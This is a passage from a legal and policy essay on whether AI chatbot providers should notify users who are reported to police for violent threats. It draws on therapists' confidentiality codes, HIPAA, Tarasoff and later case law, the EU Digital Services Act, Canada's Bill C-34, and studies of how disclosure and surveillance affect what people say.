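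If a patient endangers only himself, the GMC gives him much more say over disclosure. When an adult has the capacity to decide and refuses to allow disclosure, the doctor should usually respect that refusal, even if the patient might die as a result. The NASW is less strict and allows social workers to break confidence to prevent serious, foreseeable and imminent harm to the client.

British doctors also have a routine way of notifying patients whom they report for endangering others. A doctor may have to tell the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency that a patient is unfit to drive. Medical Protection, which advises and defends doctors, recommends telling the patient before making the report and writing to them afterwards. This is an easier case than a planned shooting because the driver has little evidence to destroy and the agency doesn't send officers to the driver's home.

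### The American duty to tell victims

The health-privacy law HIPAA contains a stricter duty to tell patients about a report, but it benefits victims. If "covered entities" such as doctors and hospitals reasonably believe that a patient is a victim of abuse, neglect or domestic violence, they may report this to a government authority when the law requires the report or the patient agrees. They may also report it when a statute or regulation expressly authorises them to and further conditions are met, for example that the professional believes the report is necessary to prevent serious harm.

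Under paragraph (c)(2) of *§ 164.512* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, a covered entity that makes such a report must "promptly inform the individual that such a report has been or will be made". It can do this verbally, and the wording allows it to report first and tell the patient soon afterwards.

The professional may stay silent in two cases. The first is when she believes that telling the patient would put the patient at risk of serious harm. The second is when she would be telling a personal representative, meaning someone who acts for the patient, and she reasonably believes that this person is responsible for the abuse and judges that telling them would be against the patient's interests. For example, a nurse who suspects that a man is starving his mother need not tell him about the report just because he manages his mother's affairs. Reports of child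 abuse fall under a different paragraph, so this duty mainly concerns adults.

The reasons for telling a victim about a report do not fully apply to a suspect. A woman whose husband has broken her arm needs to know about the report because he may blame her for it when the police arrive. If she knows, she can stay somewhere else that night. The exception also protects her, because it applies when telling her would put her in danger. The same exception would be wrong for a man planning an attack, because telling him might greatly endanger his target without endangering him.

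The regulation treats reports about crime differently. When a medical emergency happens away from the provider's premises, the clinician who responds may alert the police to a crime, its location and the identity of the perpetrator. A hospital may also give the police evidence of a crime on its own premises. Neither provision requires them to tell the suspect. But if the clinician believes the emergency resulted from abuse of the patient, the rules for victims apply. If a paramedic treated both partners after a domestic stabbing and reported the crime, the paramedic would have to tell the victim about the report, subject to the exceptions, but would not have to tell the attacker.

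Those provisions don't forbid telling the attacker, and he may have a strong interest in knowing, since the report accuses him and might be wrong. But the case for telling him has to rest on that interest and account for the danger to other people, which the exceptions for victims were not written to cover.

Chatbot users can be victims too. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a violent partner, and the provider passes the conversation to the police. HIPAA generally does not cover consumer chatbot companies, but its rule for victims would suit her case. She should hear about the report promptly and by a route her partner can't see, because an email to a shared account could be worse for her than not being told.

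### How far the comparison with AI holds

In therapy, the person who hears a threat usually also judges how serious it is, tells the client about the report and makes it. An AI company divides this work. At OpenAI, the chatbot holds the conversation, and a reviewer who has never spoken to the user decides whether to call the police. A chatbot can remind a user of the limits of confidentiality during the conversation, but it may have no information about whether a reviewer has read the conversation. The father in the example could later ask his social worker what she told the agency, but a chatbot asked the same question might only guess. Notice before a report would therefore have to come from the company, or from the chatbot acting on a message from the company.

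An AI agent that contacts the police by itself is more like a therapist, because it would both hold the conversation and make the report. But it would not have a therapist's training or professional obligations.

Under the NASW code, a social worker's primary responsibility is to promote the client's well-being, and she can face an ethics complaint before her own association if she ignores the rules. Chatbot users have no comparable body to complain to, and Anthropic's terms leave reports to the company's discretion. A company might argue that it never promised the secrecy a therapist does, so reporting a user without notice betrays no one.

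That answer gives some reason not to hold AI providers to the whole of a therapist's duty, but it is a much weaker defence of vague policies. Therapists explain the limits of confidentiality early so that clients don't assume more secrecy than they have, and a user who treats a chatbot as a diary may make the same mistake. The ACA's standard of clear language, which takes no clinical skill to meet, would also suit a provider that spreads its rules over several documents.

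Some chatbot users may eventually hear about the limits of confidentiality from a psychologist. The APA's draft would require psychologists who recommend digital therapeutics or other software to pass on "reasonably known information" about those limits, including possible access by third parties. Someone who downloads the same app without a psychologist's recommendation would have only the company's documents.

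A therapist and a provider also know different things about the person. After two months, the father's social worker has seen his face when he is angry and knows how he jokes. A provider may have far more of a user's words than any therapist writes down, yet be unable to tell who typed them. The NASW expects social workers to verify the identity and location of clients they see remotely, presumably in part for this reason. A provider that has only an email address and an internet connection to identify a user is more likely to misunderstand a threat, so it has more to learn from asking the user, but it is also less able to judge whether the answer is true.

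The therapist's third step is safer because the therapist has time with the client in person. The social worker can tell the father in the afternoon, stay with him while he takes it in, call someone to pick him up and book another appointment. The Florida woman wrote about her new gun at one in the morning. Anthropic could have reached her within seconds, but nobody from the company would have been there to see what she did next. A chatbot could have kept talking to her, which would have had some value, but she could have ended the chat at any moment.

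The GMC's phrase "safe or practicable" applies differently to an AI provider than to a doctor. A doctor's main difficulty may be reaching a patient who has left the surgery. A provider can nearly always reach the user through the account, so it could seldom claim that notice was impracticable, but it would find safety much harder to assess.

The codes leave that assessment to trained people. HIPAA's first exception depends on "professional judgment", and the GMC also treats assessing risk as a matter of professional judgment, with an offender's past behaviour as one factor. Clinicians misjudge danger too, and OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, so the gap in skill between clinicians and OpenAI may be smaller than it looks. But those experts work from text and may know nothing about the user's past behaviour. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the local police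 knew of worrying behaviour that OpenAI may have been unable to see.

If a company copied the GMC's exception word for word, a cautious reviewer could invoke it in every case, because nobody can be sure that messaging a stranger is safe. The company would need narrower exceptions, written in advance, for cases such as a user naming a target or claiming to own a weapon. It could copy the GMC's rule on records unchanged. Before calling the police, the reviewer would write down what the company had told the user or, if it had told them nothing, why. An auditor could later check whether those reasons fitted the cases, and a user who learned of the report could ask to see them.

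## What duty-to-warn law says about telling the person reported

Under their professional codes, most therapists should tell a client about a report when they can do so safely. American duty-to-warn law has the narrower aim of protecting the person the client has threatened. It mainly concerns alerts to that person and the police, and a therapist can usually comply without telling the client anything.

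### What the Tarasoff court decided

The duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a Supreme Court of California case about a killing in Berkeley in 1969. The court worked from the facts that the victim's parents alleged. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that a mental hospital should hold Poddar for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help.

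Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped further attempts to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October Poddar killed her.

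Moore had reported Poddar, who must have realised when the officers picked him up that somebody had reported him. Tarasoff, who was in danger, knew nothing about the report.

The court first ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case and in 1976 described a broader duty to protect. This duty applies when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim", which could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other reasonable steps, depending on the case. The court ruled that the parents could amend their complaint and pursue a claim over the failure to warn, but it did not find that Moore had been negligent.

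American common law ordinarily does not require anyone to control another person's conduct or to warn the people it endangers. In *Tarasoff*, the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. The resulting duty protects the potential victim, so a patient who learned of a report only when officers arrived could not use *Tarasoff* to complain that his therapist had kept it from him.

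Telling the patient could still be one of the reasonable steps in some cases. A therapist might tell a patient that she will have to call the police unless he gives his gun to his brother that afternoon, and he might do it. The court cited older cases in which a doctor had to warn a patient whose illness or medicine made driving dangerous. In both examples, though, the therapist or doctor speaks to the patient to protect other people.

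The court also told therapists to disclose a confidence only when necessary, and to do it discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as they could. This limits what outsiders learn about the patient, but he may not find out what they were told.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Part of their reasoning was that some steps, such as warning the victim, do not take away the patient's liberty. That argument is weaker for a report to the police, which can lead to an arrest, although the court accepted that some cases would require one.

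### California's statute and the other states

California codified the rule in 1985 as section 43.92 of its Civil Code. Under this section, a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone from a patient only if the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency of the threat, even if the patient never finds out.

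The law professor Anat Lior explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that the legislature renamed the duty in 2013, from a duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to "protect". The new name makes it clearer that a warning is one way to protect somebody and that other ways may be enough.

Lior counts 29 states in which therapists must warn or protect, 17 in which they may, and four that recognise no such duty in any form. Ten of the states that recognise a duty base it on court decisions rather than a statute.

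States also differ in how they let therapists respond to a threat. An Ohio therapist can arrange for a hospital to admit the patient, draw up a treatment plan aimed at removing the threat and seek a second opinion on it, or notify the police and, if feasible, the victim. A treatment plan necessarily involves the patient, but a therapist can call the police or the victim without the patient knowing. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty to warn, but a state statute allows therapists to tell medical staff or the police about a probable danger. Whether the therapist tells the patient about these steps usually depends on professional ethics and the therapist's judgment.

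### How a warning can cost a patient protection in court

A therapist who does tell the patient may change what prosecutors can use against the patient. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that lets patients keep confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists, including social workers, out of evidence in federal cases. The Court suggested in a footnote that the privilege must sometimes give way, for example if only a therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm. Federal appeal courts have since disagreed about how to treat the privilege at trial after a therapist has passed on a threat.

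In *United States v. Hayes*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, a postal worker had told mental health staff that he wanted to kill his supervisor. One of them warned her, and prosecutors charged him with threatening to murder a federal employee. They argued that he had given up the psychotherapist-patient privilege by continuing to make threats after staff told him about their duty to protect her. The court held that Hayes had not given up the privilege just by knowing that his therapists might have to warn somebody, because they had not told him that they might also testify against him. It also refused to create a general exception to the privilege for dangerous patients, so prosecutors could not use the threats as evidence.

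The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Auster* (2008). John Auster, a retired New Orleans police officer, had a history of threatening people, including staff at the company that managed his workers' compensation. His therapists had told him they would pass such threats on. When he learned his benefits would end, he threatened violence again. A therapist warned the company, and prosecutors charged Auster with extortion. The court held that prosecutors could use the threat because the privilege covers only confidential statements, and Auster could not reasonably have expected this one to stay confidential when he knew its targets would hear of it.

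So a therapist who tells a patient, "If you threaten someone, I may have to warn them," leaves the privilege intact under *Hayes*, which binds federal courts in Tennessee, but may remove it under *Auster*, which binds federal courts in Louisiana.

The courts disagreed about patients' candour as well as confidentiality. The Sixth Circuit thought that patients could accept a warning about the duty to protect, but that a further warning about criminal trials would very likely stop them from speaking openly. The Fifth Circuit thought that once patients knew the intended victim would be told of a threat, the possibility of testimony would do little more to deter them from speaking. Neither court had much evidence about how patients behave.

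California's state courts have a different rule. Section 1024 of the Evidence Code, which the *Tarasoff* judges cited, removes the privilege if the therapist has reasonable cause to believe that the patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. The patient can lose the privilege without being warned first.

A therapist who stayed quiet about the limits of confidentiality to try to preserve the privilege would do the client a disservice. The client would speak more freely, but the therapist would still have to act on a serious threat, and the client would learn of this duty from the police. An honest warning would say that the therapist may pass a threat on and that a court may later hear it.

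Chatbot users probably have no such privilege to lose, because *Jaffee* covers conversations with licensed professionals. But a notice could still weaken their defense. Prosecutors charged the Bonita Springs woman under a Florida statute that covers threats made where another person may view them. If Claude had told her after the first message that employees might read the chat, and she had still written about the gun, she would find it harder to argue that the chat was like a diary.

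A broad standing notice might also affect a user's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the state. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect privacy in their email, but suggested that a provider might defeat that expectation by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor messages. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that Google's terms, which allowed the company to review content, did not remove a user's expectation of privacy against the government. A provider that wants to inform users without weakening their protection more than necessary should therefore describe narrowly what it reads and reports.

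### What existing law requires of providers

The laws and proposals that deal directly with companies are more about when to contact the authorities than what to tell the user.

| Law or proposal | Must the provider report threats of violence? | Must it tell the user about the report? |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | No, but it may | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Yes, if it hosts the information and suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | No |
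| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No | No, but it must give reasons for closing an account |
| Proposed American duty to protect | Possibly, after staff have reviewed a flagged conversation | The proposal does not address this |
| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | No | No, but it must publish any criteria it has for reports |

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act applies only if the provider believes in good faith that the danger requires disclosure "without delay". The exception contains no rule about telling the user, so a company is free to write to the user first.

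The words "without delay" make a long wait harder to justify. If a company gave a user two days to explain a threat, a lawyer could later ask why it waited that long in an emergency. The company could answer that the threat became urgent only when the user failed to reply, or replied alarmingly. Asking a short question within the hour would be easier to defend. The Act also permits disclosure with the user's consent. A company might argue that anyone who accepted its terms had consented, and the standing notice would then benefit the company more than the user.

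Every year the Attorney General must report to the congressional judiciary committees on emergency disclosures of content to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. The report must summarise the reasons for disclosures that did not lead to criminal charges. The user is not entitled to this information, so the summary could cover someone the FBI cleared who never learns that a company reported him.

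European law can make a report compulsory. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at the users' request. If such a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a past, current or likely crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor for such information. Article 18 neither requires nor forbids telling the user about the report.

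If a hosting service removes content or suspends an account because the user has posted something illegal or broken the terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user clear and specific reasons, provided it has their contact details. The reasons must arrive no later than the date of the restriction, and must cover the facts behind the decision and how to challenge it. A report to the police does not restrict anything on the service, so Article 17 does not require the company to mention it.

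The two articles could therefore produce a notice that explains the ban but doesn't mention the report to the police. A European user banned for threatening an ex-partner would learn which messages led to the ban, and might well guess that the company had reported him. A company that feared his reaction could leave the account open until the police had acted, but he could then keep using the chatbot to plan.

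How far either article applies to chatbots is unsettled. The Act became law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and does not mention chatbots. A chatbot that saves a user's prompts in a chat history stores information the user provided, which is an argument for treating it as a host. But the storage may be incidental to generating replies, and the replies come from the company's system rather than the user. The case for coverage seems stronger for a saved threat than for Claude's answer to it, since the user wrote the threat.

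### Lior's proposal for an AI duty to protect

American law has no equivalent of Article 18 for threats of violence. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes to fill the gap by adapting *Tarasoff* into a narrow duty that begins only after an automated system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. The company might then restrict the account or, in extreme circumstances, alert the authorities or an emergency contact.

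The argument is that the company may be the only party to have seen a serious threat, and that it already has systems for detecting one. Lior adds that a duty to warn could be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, who owe their patients much stricter confidentiality.

Lior applies the idea to a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man. Gavalas killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father describes as a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to the father's complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. A duty to protect would let a court ask what Google should have done after those flags without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

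Lior also sets out several difficulties. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and company reviewers are not clinicians. Poddar's victim was easy to identify, but many violent chats name nobody, so the company may not know whom to protect. With hundreds of millions of users, even a careful system could produce many false positives. A broad duty might lead some companies to increase surveillance and others to reduce it in the belief that they could not be liable for threats they never saw. Lior expects that courts would reject such deliberate ignorance.

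*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article published in The Star, describes a disagreement over whether chatbot companies should be required to report threats. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks that companies should have to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do, and that the police should judge which threats are credible. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, says that requiring reports could make companies agents of the government and their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police.

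Unlike the therapists' codes, Marple's model would rule out telling the user, because American banks may not tell customers about these reports. Lior does not discuss whether a company should tell the user. This omission matters because the argument from weak confidentiality is much less attractive if users don't know how weak their confidentiality is.

### British Columbia's suit against OpenAI

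A court may have to consider some of these questions before any legislature does. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province and the local school district allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and an order to prevent it from happening again.

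According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, their complaint alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. If the province can prove this, it will avoid much of the difficulty about prediction, as the Tarasoffs did by alleging that Moore had in fact foreseen the killing. It would still have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. According to Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*, a separate claim by one victim's family, filed in British Columbia's own supreme court on 9 March, also alleges that staff asked to inform Canadian police.

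The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the tragedy. It may have, but Moore made a similar call in 1969 and the officers let Poddar go.

The suit, as reported, faults OpenAI for what it failed to tell the police and does not object to what it told the user. The ban had given the user a hint, though, and the attacker continued with a second account, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI told the police nothing until after the shooting.

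OpenAI has said that it did not report the user partly out of respect for the user's privacy. But Tom's Hardware notes that the company's privacy policy, its standing notice to users, already allowed it to share the personal data of users outside the United States and Europe with the authorities to protect the public. Such a clause makes it harder for a company to cite the user's privacy as a reason for not reporting.

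### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Part of the bill would create a Digital Safety Act covering large chatbot services as well as social media. The government promised that chatbot companies would have to be "transparent in terms of their reporting thresholds in crisis situations" (Canadian Heritage, *Government of Canada introduces legislation*, 2026).

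The bill does this through a digital safety plan, which each company would have to submit to a new regulator and publish in an accessible, easy-to-read format. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill as introduced, the plan must include the company's criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It must also include statistics on the notifications the company has made.

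This would legally require a standing notice, which American law does not. The words "if any" weaken the requirement, because a company that decides case by case could report users and have little to publish. If a company does have criteria, readers would see the threshold and roughly how often staff think a user has met it.

The bill would also require something close to an in-conversation warning. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. Osler's summary mentions no duty to tell the user that the police may learn of the conversation. A user who had just threatened someone could accept the help without knowing that a reviewer was deciding whether to report the threat.

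Osler also lists no duty to tell a chatbot user about a report, before or after it happens. Social media companies, by contrast, would have to notify both the person who flags harmful content and the person who posted it. For chatbots, Osler mentions only an acknowledgement to a user who reports the chatbot's own behaviour.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group campaigning against the bill, expects it to increase reports. In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more chats and pass false positives to the police. The bill does not require companies to call the police, but his prediction about their incentives is plausible. If he is right, more users would need to be told that they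 had been reported, and the bill would not give them a right to be told.

The bill may still change. It passed second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, and went to the House of Commons heritage committee. It must then pass the House and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

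By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes proposals that mostly concern the age limit for social media, addictive design and the definition of hate. None would require a company to tell users that it had reported them.

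## What happens when people are told: evidence from clinics and surveillance

When two federal appeal courts disagreed about whether a warning makes patients less candid, neither had much evidence. Researchers have gathered some, mostly in clinics and to a lesser extent online, but it is hard to interpret because reporting people and telling them about it usually happen together. A mother whose therapist reports her to a child protection agency may stop trusting therapists because of the report, the lack of a warning, or the warning itself. Separating these causes would require keeping the reporting rules the same and changing only what people are told about them, and few studies come close to doing that.

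### Whether stating the limits makes people say less

In the clearest experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), researchers randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

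| What the doctor promised | Students who would return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 of 175 (53%) |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 122 of 196 (62%) |
| Complete confidentiality | 137 of 190 (72%) |

A promise of either kind also raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health, from 39% among those who heard no promise to 46.5% among those who heard one.

Mentioning the exceptions therefore lowered the share of returning patients by ten percentage points. But a doctor who has to report some things can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, and neither can an AI provider that sends conversations to the police. They can honestly either state the exceptions or say nothing, and in this trial stating them did better by nine points. The nine-point difference is less certain than the ten-point one. A rough calculation from the published counts gives it a p-value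 of about 0.08, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

I would expect the result to depend heavily on what people assume when nobody tells them anything.

 

Many teenagers seem to assume that doctors will tell their parents what they say. *Confidentiality in health care*, an earlier survey of 1,295 high school students, found that only about a third knew they had a right to confidentiality on specific health issues, and that a quarter would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Even a limited promise of confidentiality is reassuring to a student who expects none, but the same words are unwelcome to a chatbot user who thinks of the chat as a diary. A standing notice could therefore make some users more open and others less so, and the Californian result can't be assumed to apply to software.

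The students were also imagining a visit, and most of what they were asked about would never lead to a report. The trial doesn't show whether a teenager planning an attack would say less. The researchers were more worried about the harmless majority, and called for research to find a statement that explains the exceptions without discouraging teenagers from seeking care for matters nobody has to report. AI providers need a statement like this too, since nearly all the conversations a notice might discourage are ones no reviewer would send to the police.

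Evidence about adults in therapy comes mainly from their therapists. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) cites two surveys taken after the *Tarasoff* ruling. In the 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In the 1993 survey, 60% felt that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. The therapists were guessing at what patients had left unsaid, and Edwards warns that they also had a motive to exaggerate, because the ruling exposed them to lawsuits and they wanted it overturned.

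By contrast, *Mental health professionals' experiences reporting suspected child abuse and maltreatment* (Weinstein et al., 2000) surveyed therapists who had reported child abuse and found that most thought explaining the limits of confidentiality had not deterred clients from entering treatment. But clinicians rarely meet the people who were deterred. Despite the professional codes, about 40% of those surveyed had waited until something reportable came up to explain the limits, which means many of their clients had entered treatment without hearing the explanation that might have deterred them.

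### Whether telling a client before a report ends the relationship

The same survey has the most useful figures on what happens after a report. Weinstein's team wrote to mental health professionals who had reported a case to New York State's child abuse register in 1993, and 258 each described one case. They had typically learned of the abuse about three months into therapy. Even very experienced clinicians usually consulted someone before reporting. Most told the client directly before making the report, but they did not usually make the call with the client in the room. Afterwards, most did something extra, such as phoning the client or arranging more sessions.

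The clinicians said that in over 72% of cases the report did not disrupt the relationship, and that in many it helped the therapy. In about 27%, the client stayed resistant or left therapy soon afterwards. Other clients resisted at first but later stopped.

These numbers are fairly encouraging about reporting a client openly, but measuring how much the openness contributed would require a comparison with similar clients whose therapists reported them in secret. Those clients might have left more often because they felt betrayed, or less often because some would never have found out who made the call. Since a therapist can keep a client by deceiving him, the number who stay is an imperfect test of whether telling them was right.

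People may stay out of fear rather than trust. In interview research, some parents said they took care never to miss an appointment because they feared that someone would report them. A therapist could easily mistake their attendance for evidence that the relationship had survived.

Two further surveys looked at what distinguished the cases that went well:

- Weinstein, Levine and colleagues (2001), in *Therapist Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse and Maltreatment*, had accounts from 176 professionals. Outcomes were better when the relationship had been good beforehand, when the client had been in treatment longer and when the therapist handled the report more effectively. These professionals came from the same register and the same year as the 258, so the two samples may overlap.
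- Steinberg, Levine and Doueck (1997), in *Effects of Legally Mandated Child-Abuse Reports on the Therapeutic Relationship*, surveyed 907 licensed psychologists across the United States. Outcomes varied with the strength of the relationship, the strain between the therapist's roles, how explicit the therapist had been, whether the therapy was for a family or an individual, and whether the client was the abuser.

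Explicitness is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring notice, but therapists choose how explicit to be. If a therapist were frank with clients she expected to take it well and vague with those who frightened her, frankness would be linked to good outcomes even if it had no effect.

The last factor on Steinberg's list matters for AI because the person reported in the published chatbot cases was the suspect. A therapist may report abuse that her client committed, suffered or merely knew about, so the average reaction across all three groups is a poor guide to how suspects react.

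Therapists interviewed at length about reporting tend to describe it more negatively than those who fill in questionnaires. In *Consequences and Dilemmas in Therapeutic Relationships with Families*, Anderson, Steinberg and colleagues (1992) interviewed 30 therapists who had recently made a report. The therapists said their relationships with clients changed, especially with families, where it became unclear who the client was and whose interests the therapist should protect. McTavish, Kimber and colleagues (2017) reviewed qualitative research on people legally required to report and found negative experiences in 73% of the articles and positive ones in 14%. The negative accounts included damaged relationships with clients and the deaths of children after they were removed from their families.

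That 73% and Weinstein's 72% can both be right. McTavish and colleagues counted articles, and an article counted as negative if it contained a bad experience, even if most of the reports it covered went smoothly. And a child's death after removal is a consequence of what the authorities did with the report, which better notice to the parents would not have prevented.

All of this evidence comes from the people who made the reports. Studies less often include the people who were reported, and the parents who do appear are mostly mothers, many of them coping with addiction or a violent partner. Some avoided services, or kept quiet about violence or drug use, because they feared a report. Those whom a professional had reported often remembered feeling angry, betrayed, confused and uninformed. A few mothers who had already recognised that someone was abusing their child felt relieved that help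 had come. Advance notice could plausibly reduce the confusion, but it seems much less likely to ease the anger of a parent whose child has been taken into care.

These clinicians had known the client for months before announcing the report, and they followed up afterward. An AI provider that copied only the announcement would omit most of what they did. A provider that bans the user when it makes the report has no relationship to repair and has closed the obvious place for a second conversation. The 72% is therefore probably too optimistic as a forecast for software. However, a user who leaves in anger loses a chatbot account, which is a smaller loss than a course of treatment.

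### Whether reporting duties change violence

If reporting duties drive dangerous people away from treatment, they could cause the violence they are supposed to prevent. Edwards, an economist, tested this with American homicide figures from 1981 to 2003, a period in which about 80% of states changed their duty-to-warn law in some way. The basic model is:

ln(h) = αm + βd + γX + state effect + year effect + error

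Here h is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in a given state and year. The variable m is 1 if the state then required therapists to act on a patient's threat, and 0 otherwise; d is 1 if the state allowed therapists to act but did not require it, and 0 otherwise. X stands for many other influences, including unemployment, police spending and cocaine arrests. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national changes, such as the fall in crime in the 1990s. Edwards effectively compared each state with itself before and after its law changed, using the other states to estimate what would have happened anyway.

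Homicides rose by an estimated 5% or so under a mandatory duty to warn. The published version of the study, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), puts the increase at 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people, which would be about 20 more killings a year in a state of five million. A companion paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards 2013), looked at suicide in a similar way.

| Outcome | Estimated change under duty-to-warn laws |
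|---|---|
| All homicides | Up about 5% |
| Homicides in which killer and victim were not strangers | Up about 12% |
| Car theft, larceny and robbery | Nothing beyond chance |
| Suicides among teenagers | Up about 9% |
| Suicides among adults | No effect |

Several checks support the homicide result. The effect was larger for killings by someone the victim knew, where a rule about identifiable victims should matter most. The laws did not predict theft or robbery, as they might have if states had passed them during general crime waves. Homicides also did not rise in the two years before a state passed its law.

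The size of the effect is harder to accept. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would require killings by this group to increase by half, unless many of the additional killers had stayed away from treatment. Edwards thinks some people did stay away. But if the laws had kept that many adults out of therapy, one might expect adult suicides to rise as well, and they did not. Perhaps violent adults avoided therapists while suicidal ones kept coming, but the data can't show whether this happened.

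A more basic problem for the question of notice is that the model includes what the law was but not what therapists told their patients. In a state that has just adopted a mandatory duty, one therapist might explain the new rule to every patient, and some of them might stop mentioning violent thoughts. Another might say nothing and report a patient, who then quits therapy. A third might stop accepting angry young men because she is afraid of being sued. If violence rises afterwards, the homicide figures can't show which of these responses was responsible, and only the first would count against telling people beforehand. Edwards says the analysis does not address whether patients' silence or therapists' caution matters more.

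After *Tarasoff*, psychologists also became 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital against their will, according to an early survey that Edwards cites. A patient might reasonably keep quiet to avoid being committed, whether or not anyone had explained the limits of confidentiality.

States that allowed therapists to report threats, but did not require it, offer a partial test of whether hearing that a threat might not stay private is enough to cause harm. Patients there could hear this too, so if it were enough, homicides should also have risen in those states. Edwards found no significant effect there. This is mildly reassuring for American AI companies, whose reports of threats are also voluntary, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real increase.

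Even if notice did silence some patients, the lesson for chatbots would depend on whether talking to one makes a violent person less dangerous. Edwards's explanation depends on therapy having this effect, so that patients who stop talking miss treatment. If a chatbot only listens, or helps with the planning, a user who stops typing misses no treatment, although the company can no longer notice him from what he types.

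### How people behave online when they learn of monitoring

The leaks about the US National Security Agency in June 2013 come closer to the ideal experiment than any of the clinical evidence. The agency had been collecting data for years, so the main change that month was that the public found out. Researchers could test for a chilling effect, in which people say less or search for less because they fear the consequences.

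In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views dropped after the leaks, and the longer trend also changed. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in eleven countries and found that searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Both studies measured what people did, so they don't depend on therapists' memories or on teenagers' predictions of how they would act.

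Other news could explain part of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing had happened less than two months earlier, and interest in terrorism would have faded anyway. The leaks were also a frightening way to learn about secret mass surveillance. A calm explanation of when, and how rarely, a company calls the police might put off fewer people. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot at night may also carry on regardless, because the habit is harder to give up than reading an encyclopaedia article.

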